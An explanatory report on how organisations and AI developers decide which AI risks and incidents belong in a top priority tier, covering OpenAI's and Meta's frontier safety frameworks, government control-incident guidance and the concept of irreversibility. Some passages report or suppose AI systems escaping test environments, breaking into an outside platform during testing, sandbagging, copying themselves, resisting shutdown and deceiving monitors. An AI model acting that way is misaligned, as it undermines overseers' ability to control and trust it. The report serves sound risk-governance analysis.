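# Criteria for placing AI risks in the highest incident priority tier

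## What a highest priority tier is and what it sets in motion

A highest priority tier is the top class in an organisation's ranking of risks or incidents. Cases in this tier get people, money and decisions before any others. Software companies label it P0, SEV-0 or SEV-1 ("SEV" is short for severity, and the lowest number marks the worst case). Elsewhere the label may be "Critical", or "Level 5" on a scale that counts upwards. Much of the written guidance comes from people who keep websites running and computer networks secure. AI developers and the governments that oversee them have begun to apply it to a much wider range of problems, from a chatbot that makes up an answer to a model that helps a criminal build a biological weapon.

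Three tests help determine whether an AI risk belongs in the highest priority tier. A harm meets the irreversibility test if nobody can restore the earlier state. It meets the speed test if there is very little time between detecting the problem and its impact. It meets the survival test if it could cause human extinction, or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. Published frameworks rarely use all three tests under these names, and most use "severe" or "catastrophic" instead of "survival".

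### Hazards, risks, incidents and near misses

In ordinary usage, a hazard is anything that could cause harm, and a risk is a measure of that possible harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, treats risk as a function of how probable an event is and how severe its consequences would be. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if many people live nearby.

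An incident is an event that has happened or is happening, but official definitions differ on how much harm an event must cause to count as one. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard", a use of the word that is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes events that have already occurred.

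In October 2026, three US agencies set a different threshold in voluntary guidance for companies that train and test AI agents, which are systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal. The agencies were NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and NSA (the National Security Agency). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), which is the Trump administration's term, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Its definition of an "SI control incident" covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if they cause no damage to outsiders.

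Suppose an agent escapes its test environment and looks around without changing anything. Under the agencies' definition, this is an incident if the action was significant, but under the OECD's it is a hazard at most. The choice of definition affects tiering because a company that opens a file only after harm has occurred will have a top tier full of cases where the best time to act has passed.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. NIST, NSA and CISA define the term more narrowly for control incidents, as an occurrence that fell short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. Near misses are worth recording because they expose weak controls without causing harm.

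An AI system can also be either the target or the cause of an incident. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for a NIST workshop (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), separates attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model or poisoning its training data, from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. Security teams have long experience with such attacks but much less with harm from systems that nobody has broken into.

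### How severity and urgency give a priority

Severity is how bad a harm is or could be, urgency is how soon somebody must act to make a difference, and priority is the order in which an organisation handles its cases. Rootly, a company that sells incident-management software, gives the example of an engineer who sees checkout errors in one region at 14:02 and declares a SEV2. By 14:15 the failure has spread to a second region and the error rate has doubled, so the incident commander, the person in charge of the response, raises it to SEV1. The incident is now more severe because more customers cannot pay. It is also more urgent, because the fault is visibly spreading and delay would do more harm than it would have at 14:02.

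Two more faults occur the same afternoon. The shop's archive of old invoices goes down for every customer, and a banner shows the wrong closing time for a sale that ends at three o'clock. The archive failure affects more people than the checkout errors did at first, but it won't get worse overnight. Correcting the banner is only useful within the next hour, but hardly anyone suffers if it stays wrong. The checkout errors come first because they are both serious and urgent. A company might have started with the archive if it considered only how many people were affected, or with the banner if it considered only the time left.

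Many companies use a single number to rate both an incident's impact and its priority. Atlassian, which makes software for technical teams, recommends using severity levels this way. This is quick, and it mostly works for a web service because the worst outages are usually the most urgent. The severity of an AI risk is a less reliable guide to its urgency.

NIST's general guide to incident response, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), divides the assessment of an incident into separate steps. Responders first check that a reported incident is real, then estimate its severity and how urgently it needs a response. In a closer review, they sort it by type, such as ransomware or a data breach, and decide how fast to move based on its scope, its likely impact, how time-critical it is and what resources are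 available. Because no organisation has enough people to handle everything at once, Nelson and colleagues advise against taking incidents in order of arrival. They describe assessing an incident's overall risk and setting its priority accordingly as perhaps the most critical decisions in the process.

They also list factors that could inform that judgement: how critical the affected asset is, how the incident affects functions and data, what stage the activity has reached, who the attacker is, and how feasible recovery is. This last factor closely resembles the irreversibility test, and the time-critical nature of an incident closely resembles the speed test. The list includes nothing like human survival, as expected in a guide to securing computer networks, so anyone who wants a survival test in an AI scheme has to take it from outside ordinary incident practice.

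The United States does not yet have an official scale for AI incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to establish severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, but the same document lists severity scores as an area for future work. NIST plans to adapt its general guide for use with AI, though MeriTalk reports that the plan has no deadlines. For now, a developer that wants a top tier has to write its own rules for what belongs in it.

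### Standing risks and live incidents

Organisations assign tiers to both standing risks and live incidents, and the rules for one do not always apply to the other. A standing risk is a kind of harm that has not happened but that an organisation prepares for. A live incident is an event, under way or just discovered, that someone must respond to.

Catastrophic loss of control is a standing risk. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. That possibility does not require an immediate response, but people do have to write emergency protocols before they need them. The checkout failure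 is a live incident, and a protocol that someone starts writing at 14:15 will come too late to help with it.

Organisations rank standing risks to decide what to prepare for, and live incidents to decide whom to alert and what to stop. Nelson and colleagues make much the same distinction in their model of incident response. In that model, the response consists of detection, response and recovery, while governance, risk identification and protective measures support it without being part of it.

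A criterion that works well for one of these rankings can be useless for the other. PagerDuty's *Severity Levels*, the published scale of a company that sells alerting software, gives its top level to a system in a critical state that is "actively impacting a large number of customers". A responder can check the number of affected customers on a screen in seconds. But for an engineered pandemic that nobody has started, the number affected today is zero, so a planner who ranked by it would put the pandemic below any minor fault that is affecting customers now.

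The survival test has the opposite weakness. Planners can take their time deciding whether a kind of event could end in extinction and rank it accordingly, but a responder looking at twenty lines of unexplained network traffic cannot. If the rule requires evidence that humanity is in danger, hardly any live incident will qualify while responders can still act on it. If the rule only requires that someone can imagine a path from the traffic to a catastrophe, a great many incidents will qualify.

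Probability also means something different once an incident is live. For a standing risk, it is half of the calculation, because a likely disaster deserves more preparation than a remote one. In a live incident, the event has already occurred, and the remaining uncertainty is about what exactly is happening and how far it will spread.

Scenarios defined in advance can connect the two rankings. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers write a control policy with intended responses to defined scenarios and build the infrastructure to enforce it automatically. A planner who has put a standing risk in the top tier can therefore translate it into events that a responder or a monitor can detect, such as an agent copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside machine. The responder then only needs to recognise the scenario, because someone has already done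 the reasoning about survival.

### What membership sets in motion

In Rootly's phrase, "a severity that changes nothing about the response is just decoration." A place in the highest tier typically changes five things.

An incident in the highest priority tier prompts immediate calls to responders at any hour. In an example from PagerDuty's *Incident Severity Classification*, a SEV-1 triggers automated phone calls to the on-call engineer, their manager and the incident commander, notifies executives and updates the public status page. A SEV-5 only creates a ticket. Phone calls may come too late for incidents involving AI agents. According to MeriTalk, participants in the NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react.

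Somebody also gains the authority to halt work. Nelson and colleagues want an organisation's policy to state in advance which roles may disconnect or shut down technology. They also suggest that organisations consider automating some containment while ensuring responders can still act manually. The 2026 guidance goes further for AI. Its practices include automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a concern from the same workshop that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to many tools and connected services.

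The decision moves up to senior people. Nelson and colleagues distinguish escalation, which generally means more resources or time, from elevation, which usually means a higher level of management joins the response. The highest tier normally brings both. Leadership may decide whether to take drastic steps, such as shutting down or rebuilding a critical service, because those steps also cause harm. The National Law Review notes that under the 2026 practices, an organisation should start or resume a training run or evaluation only when its leadership is satisfied with the risk.

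Outsiders are also told about an incident in the highest tier. They may include customers, regulators, the police and anyone whose systems the incident has affected, and the law often sets the terms of notification. Notification can bring help as well as scrutiny. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, as they stood in 2024, a US federal agency that reported an incident would receive a risk rating within one hour. But telling people about an incident does not contain it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority after the event, from response, which happens in real time. It warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond.

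Finally, the tier draws on money and staff that the organisation has set aside. Leadership allocates the funding, and the responders may be employees, contractors or specialists on call. For a standing risk, being in the tier mostly means having access to these resources, since there is nothing yet to halt and nobody to notify. The reserve pays for drills, monitoring and outside evaluators, and the organisation has to maintain it even in years without an incident.

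### Why the tier has to stay small

Everything on that list is scarce, and a tier works only by putting some cases ahead of others. If forty incidents all carry the top label, responders can't use it to decide which to open first, and will probably handle the incidents in the order they came in. If forty standing risks have an equal claim on one preparedness team, each gets a fortieth of its time.

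Assigning more people to one incident doesn't always help either. Splunk's *Incident Severity Levels 1-5 Explained*, another software vendor's guide, describes the "all hands on deck" response to a large outage as usually counterproductive, because people duplicate or contradict one another's work. In one of Rootly's invented examples, a firm counts three SEV0s in a quarter, down from seven. These figures suggest roughly how many such incidents a company can have and still give each its full attention.

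Common advice on live incidents seems to recommend the opposite. PagerDuty tells its staff not to argue about severity during an incident but to assume the highest level and review it afterwards. Rootly also recommends rounding up when in doubt, reasoning that overrating an incident interrupts some evenings, while underrating one slows the response while customers are being harmed. That reasoning depends on how disruptive a false alarm is, and one that stops a training run is more disruptive than one that interrupts an evening.

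Rounding up need not put too many incidents in the top tier if the first rating is provisional. Rootly expects teams to lower ratings as freely as they raise them as facts come in, so an incident can enter the tier on suspicion and leave within the hour. It also helps if worried engineers can call in colleagues without declaring a SEV-1. PagerDuty's *What is an Incident?* lets any employee start a coordinated response at any time, and the company allows such a response for lower-severity problems too.

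## The criteria AI developers publish

AI developers rank standing risks in policies called frontier safety frameworks. In each, a company names the extreme risks it tracks in its most capable models, the point at which a model becomes capable enough to pose them, and what the company will do then. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs. Other companies followed after signing the Seoul Commitments, voluntary pledges from a 2024 AI summit.

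Many of these companies also have broader policies for everyday AI risks. A framework adds scrutiny for a short list of risks, much as the nuclear and financial industries take exceptional precautions against some risks and manage the rest routinely. For a standing risk, being on that list is the closest equivalent to a P0 label. OpenAI and Meta have both published the criteria a risk must meet to be listed.

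### OpenAI's five tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for the capabilities the company tracks most closely. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding security flaws in software. OpenAI asks whether the risk a capability creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability has to meet all five criteria.

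OpenAI considers a risk plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) could lead to severe harm. It sets no minimum probability for the pathway.

A risk is measurable if OpenAI can build or adopt tests of a model's abilities that closely track the potential for that harm. A very serious risk can fail this criterion because nobody has worked out how to test for it yet.

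A risk counts as severe only if a plausible threat model (an account of who or what would cause the harm, and how) leads to severe harm. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

A risk is net new if nobody could cause the same outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI. The comparison includes scale, cost and the kind of attacker, so a weapon that governments already possess can count if AI would make it available to amateurs. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as a baseline. If the baseline were whatever people can use today, a risk would stop counting as net new as soon as a rival's chatbot offered the same help, and it could be removed from the list just as it was becoming more common.

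A risk meets the last criterion if its harm is either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm is instantaneous if people feel it as soon as the outcome occurs, and irremediable if it becomes inevitable because no feasible measure can remedy it.

Suppose a model could guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a known pathogen. The pathway is easy to describe, and OpenAI has tests covering the information a person would need at five stages, from the first idea to release. An outbreak could kill thousands, and the same person could not have made the pathogen with the tools of 2021. The last criterion is harder to apply, because nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, but vaccines and quarantine may prevent many of the deaths. OpenAI does not specify how much of a harm people must be able to repair for it to count as remediable.

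OpenAI's term "instantaneous" is also narrower than it looks, because it measures time from when the outcome occurs, whereas the speed test measures from when somebody detects the problem. If hackers spend a month inside a power grid's control system before they cut the supply, the blackout is instantaneous in OpenAI's sense because it harms people at once. But a defender who found the hackers on the second day would have had four weeks to remove them.

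None of the five criteria mentions human survival. Extinction and an attack that killed five thousand people would both meet the definition of severe harm, and the criteria have no higher class to separate them.

### Where the line for severe harm falls

OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, which is the usual argument for keeping a top tier small. Others set lower thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum finds no standard figure among developers but gives tens of billions of dollars as its measure of large-scale economic damage. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic under the UK register but fall below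 OpenAI's threshold.

OpenAI uses a much lower figure when it deals with regulators. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. This framework covers, among other things, the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Its definition of the risks it covers sets no condition on how quickly the harm occurs or whether it can be repaired. Two of its four categories, harmful manipulation and loss of control, are not tracked categories in the Preparedness Framework.

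The two documents serve different purposes. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including where its own practice goes further than the law. A company can reasonably list more risks to meet its legal duties than it lists as its most serious concerns, but this makes the claim that OpenAI covers loss of control ambiguous unless the list is specified.

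### Tracked and Research Categories

A capability whose risk meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI's three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement means the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI maintains a threat model for each category, tests new models against it, and prepares safeguards for when a model becomes capable enough to need them.

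A capability that could contribute to severe harm but does not meet the criteria can become a Research Category. There are five of these:

- long-range autonomy, which is carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction;
- sandbagging, which is performing differently in tests than in real use, for instance by hiding an ability;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which is surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources;
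- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or models that monitor it;
- nuclear and radiological capabilities, which are those that would help someone create such a threat.

OpenAI develops threat models and tests for these capabilities and shares summaries of its findings where it can.

Some of the harms on this second list are as severe as any on the first. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological capabilities there because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and because legal controls and scarce materials already hinder anyone trying to build a weapon. It left autonomous replication there because the threat models were not mature enough, and it plans to move the capability to the tracked list if they mature.

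The measurability criterion makes sense for a company choosing which evaluations to run on its models before release, but it would be a poor rule for live incidents. If engineers found a model copying itself to outside servers, the lack of a good benchmark for self-copying would not justify putting the incident in a lower tier.

Self-improvement shows how OpenAI applies the criteria. Until 2025 it was part of a broader category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI separated it because it saw a distinct risk that was plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable", in that AI capabilities could accelerate in a way that is hard to track, with severe consequences that are hard to predict. OpenAI defines a harm as irremediable if it is inevitable once the outcome has occurred, but it accepted self-improvement on the weaker ground that the harm might be irremediable. The stricter standard would be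 hard to apply to something that has never happened.

### The High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each Tracked Category. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm. It reaches Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of creating a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. The table paraphrases the thresholds in OpenAI's framework.

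| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment, completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds unknown flaws and builds working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal |
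| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace |

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Test scores inform the rating, but the group also weighs other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are.

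Critical therefore differs from High in the novelty of the threat. Speed and irreversibility help decide whether a category is on the list, but OpenAI does not use them as formal tests for the top level. They appear there only in its descriptions of what could go wrong. For biology, it warns that millions could die and that society would have few safeguards. For self-improvement, it warns that new risks, including risks to human control of the system, could emerge faster than the company's oversight can identify and reduce them. This is the closest the framework comes to the survival test.

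In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, and its instruction for all three categories was to halt further development until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, lists this gap among the framework's weaknesses. It also notes that cybersecurity is the only category whose thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. At the High level, self-improvement requires only better security, which is odd because OpenAI itself mentions losing control of the system in that category. The framework does separately list a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy.

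High and Critical describe what a model could do, and OpenAI rates live incidents separately. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with procedures for deciding whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify, but does not give the plan's severity levels. OpenAI has published its criteria for rating a model Critical, but neither framework states what would make an incident its top priority.

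### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company believes the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had also found that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said its tighter safety measures were not solely a response to the breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

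OpenAI added the five criteria in April 2025, so they are among the newer parts of the document. OpenAI's complaint about the framework's age is therefore not evidence that it plans to change them.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by mid-November 2026. When OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* linked to the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for its safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. That framework could be part of the rewrite or a separate document. On 16 November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the Preparedness Framework as a combination of automated tests and deeper expert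 assessments, which matches the 2025 text.

OpenAI's practice has changed more than its published criteria. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Constantin also describes new monitoring that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. These measures change how OpenAI handles a dangerous model without adding a new test for which risks to track.

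In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But on the evidence so far, Astra reached that level before the update.

### Meta's four tests

OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* influenced its criteria. Meta's four criteria require a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. The wording is nearly the same as OpenAI's, with "catastrophic" in place of "severe". As in OpenAI's criteria, a risk can meet the last criterion through either speed or irreversibility.

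The main difference is that Meta does not require a risk to be measurable. A risk that nobody can test for yet can still meet all four of Meta's criteria, but at OpenAI it could be a Research Category at most. Meta's approach makes it harder to exclude a serious risk because no test exists, while OpenAI's makes it more likely that someone can tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Both are useful in a tier meant to trigger action. A company could get most of the benefit by including risks it cannot yet measure and responding to them differently, such as by urgently developing tests.

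### What the frameworks have in common

The Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members' frameworks in June 2025 and described four features of the risks that such frameworks suit best. The model must add to the danger rather than replace an equally effective tool, such as a search engine. The harm could be severe and large in scale. There must be a credible pathway to that harm. The impact could also be instantaneous or irreversible, which the forum calls "Velocity and Irreversibility".

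These are close to Meta's tests, but the forum explains more fully why it includes speed. Risks of this kind usually lack adequate warning signs, so developers may not have enough time to react. This is closer to the speed test than OpenAI's "instantaneous" is, because it concerns the time available to respond. In the power grid example, a month of detectable activity would count toward that time.

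The forum is less consistent about how the two tests combine. In its list of features, an impact can be instantaneous or irreversible, but in its introduction it describes frameworks as focusing on risks that are "severe and irreversible", with no mention of speed. A fast but repairable harm therefore qualifies only under the list. The forum's "irreversible" also differs from OpenAI's "irremediable", because a harm that cannot be reversed may still be compensated or contained.

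The forum states that an unlikely risk can be credible and that the potential for catastrophe can justify including it. It also warns developers against becoming too speculative, since they have little evidence about how such harms would occur. These two positions are hardest to reconcile for threats to human survival, which have the largest stakes and the fewest precedents.

Every member's framework includes risks from at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as AI systems acting against human intentions or improving themselves rapidly. The Frontier Model Forum describes autonomous behaviour as entirely new and without established methods of assessment. Developers still appear to want it on their lists, which suggests that few of them would exclude a risk solely because it fails OpenAI's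 measurability test.

The forum also reports that developers disagree about the baseline for judging a model's risk. Some use a fixed point in the past, and others use what competing models already make possible. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent but could hold back a careful company while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline adapts to events but allows what the forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model seems to add only a little risk to the last.

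OpenAI's approach is partly fixed and partly dependent on what its rivals do. It measures risks against a 2021 baseline, so a risk stays on the tracked list even after rivals' models begin to pose it. But if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of its own models. It must first confirm the release, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The risk would stay in the tier but require weaker safeguards than before.

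### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when it made its survey. The forum's four features are therefore a fair description of what these companies' frameworks have in common, including the framework of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. But the forum describes the frameworks together and does not attribute each feature to a company, so one cannot infer that Anthropic or Microsoft would leave a risk off its list because the harm was slow and easy to repair.

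The survey also may not reflect the frameworks' wording in late 2026. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each produced a second-generation framework by June 2025, and the forum expects companies to keep adding and amending risks. The forum did not list xAI among its members, so the survey can't be used to compare xAI's framework with the others.

| Document | Irreversibility | Speed | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
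| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes, as "irremediable"; speed can take its place | Yes, but counted from the outcome to the harm | Implied at most, in the mention of human control; the threshold is "severe harm" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Not in its definition | Not in its definition | Implied at most, through the loss of control category |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Yes, as "irremediable"; speed can take its place | Yes, as "instantaneous" | No separate test; the threshold is "catastrophic" |
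| Frontier Model Forum, survey of members including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft | Yes, as "potentially irreversible"; speed can take its place | Yes, with lack of warning as the reason | Implied at most, through autonomous behaviour; the threshold is severe, large-scale harm |

Developers thus use irreversibility and speed to choose their top risks, usually as alternative criteria. None of these four documents has a separate test for human survival, so anyone who wants extinction to rank above a disaster that kills thousands has to add that rule.

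### How firmly the criteria bind

A published criterion is useful only if it constrains what a company does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines how much the frameworks of twelve companies commit them to. The researchers, at SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. They published all 780 scores, each with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

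The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was demanding because it came from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it. To see what was achievable now, Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company matching the highest score on each criterion would get 54%.

| Area | Median score | Best of peers on every criterion |
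|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | 75% |

These figures measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. Scoring a document also involves judgement, and Campos, one of the researchers, helped write the risk management proposal they used as their benchmark. Still, outsiders have little other evidence for predicting how a company will treat a new risk.

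The lowest median, 16%, is for identifying risks, the step where a company decides what belongs on its list. When a company explains why it excluded a risk, outsiders can check the decision. OpenAI gives specific grounds for not tracking nuclear capabilities, so a reader can connect them to the measurability test, dispute the decision, or notice when the grounds no longer hold. OpenAI gave outsiders much less to check when it removed persuasion from the tracked list in 2025. It pointed to its definition of severe harm and stated that the risks did not fit the criteria, without going through the criteria one by one.

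All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk they are willing to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI gives numbers for severe harm but not for the probability it would accept. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and reasonable people could disagree about whether a one in a thousand chance of thousands of deaths is small enough.

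Most companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories they have already chosen, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Aviation could build its safety rules by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues point out that this may not work for AI, because some potential harms are irreversible or global and would leave no chance to try again. The irreversibility test can only help with such a harm if someone has already thought of it.

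## Irreversibility

A change is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state. People apply the word to an event, the harm it causes, and the choices it closes off, often without specifying which. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that relied on the concept and found that 74.7% gave no definition. Much of the careful work on irreversibility comes from environmental science and economics, so many of the standard examples are about forests and endangered species.

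### Three senses of the word

If an AI agent working for a hospital emails patient records to a stranger, the event is irreversible because nobody can unsend the email. The harm may still be repairable, since the stranger might delete the file unread.

A reversible event can also cause irreversible harm. If an agent cuts the power to a ward, an engineer may restore it within the hour, but a patient on a ventilator may already have died. When OpenAI and Meta list harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", they are concerned with whether people can repair the harm, not whether they can undo the event.

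A decision can also be irreversible because it removes options that people may want later. If a hospital hands its scheduling to an AI system and dismisses everyone who knew how to do the job, the change may not harm any patients at first. But if the system proves unreliable a year later, the hospital cannot simply switch it off, because it has no staff who can take over the scheduling.

Whether a harm is repairable depends partly on what counts as repair. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) defines a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if whatever people can do is not enough. A company can pay the family of someone its product killed, but few people would say the payment repaired the loss. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) explains this by describing some goods as incommensurable with money, meaning that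 people do not value them on the same scale. These goods still have finite value. People will spend only so much to protect an endangered species, but they would not regard that amount of cash as a replacement for it.

Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of irreversibility, and considers whether each one only describes a change or also evaluates it. The word is neutral in physics, but in environmental research it usually also implies that the change is bad. Buhr and colleagues found that some scientists use it mainly as a warning. Of a further 319 articles that used the word only in passing, 38.1% contained a warning. If engineers also use "irreversible" to mean "alarming", the word can't help them decide which risks belong in the highest tier.

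### Irreversibility as a matter of degree

People can replant a forest, rebuild a power station or reconstruct a database from paper records if they have enough money and time. Sunstein therefore suggests placing changes on a continuum according to how much they would cost to reverse. It runs from changes that are cheap to reverse to those that no amount of money can reverse, such as a death.

Whether a harm is irreversible depends as much on how long reversal would take as on how much it would cost. Buhr and colleagues distinguish "relative" irreversibility, where a harm can't be reversed on a timescale people care about, from "categorical" irreversibility, where it can't be reversed at all. A melted glacier might return over many thousands of years, but that is too late for people who depend on its water now.

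Whether damage counts as irreversible can depend on the choice of timescale. Buhr and colleagues quote two definitions from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body. Its fifth report calls a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself did. Its sixth report instead compares the recovery time with the timescale of interest. Suppose an attacker wipes an organization's servers in ten minutes and engineers need three days to rebuild them. If we count repair as recovery, the damage is irreversible under the fifth report's definition because three days is far longer than ten minutes. Under the sixth report's definition, it is reversible for a company that can survive a week offline but irreversible for a hospital that can't survive a day. The sixth report's definition suits incident response better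 because it takes into account how long the people affected can cope.

European regulators have had to turn the concept into a legal test. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report certain serious incidents, including "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists factors that point to irreversibility:

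- the disruption requires people to rebuild physical infrastructure, or destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available;
- it contaminates water, soil or air;
- it destroys or corrupts essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably reconstruct;
- it permanently disables a critical site, such as a power substation, that would take years to repair or replace;
- it destroys a satellite whose replacement would typically take years.

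Most of these are not strictly irreversible, since a utility can eventually replace a substation. The Commission in effect treats a delay of years as permanent, which is reasonable because people need electricity in the meantime. A company could do the same for AI incidents by setting a time limit. For example, it could treat a harm as irreversible if the company could not repair most of the damage within 90 days using resources it can realistically obtain.

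A responder may not know at first whether damage is irreversible. Providers have at most two days to report a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption, so they could miss the deadline if they wait for proof. The European Commission recommends submitting an initial report if it is still unclear by then whether the disruption is irreversible.

### Why it deserves weight beyond severity

A separate irreversibility test would count the same harm twice if irreversibility mattered only because it makes harm more severe. A permanent illness is worse than one that lasts a week, so a planner who has estimated the total harm has already counted its permanence.

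Two papers from 1974 gave a different reason to care about irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered decisions about developing natural areas, such as whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, the planners don't yet know how much people will value the forest in future. If they preserve it, they can find out and still clear it later, but if they clear it now, the information will come too late to use. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra benefit, called option value, which a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

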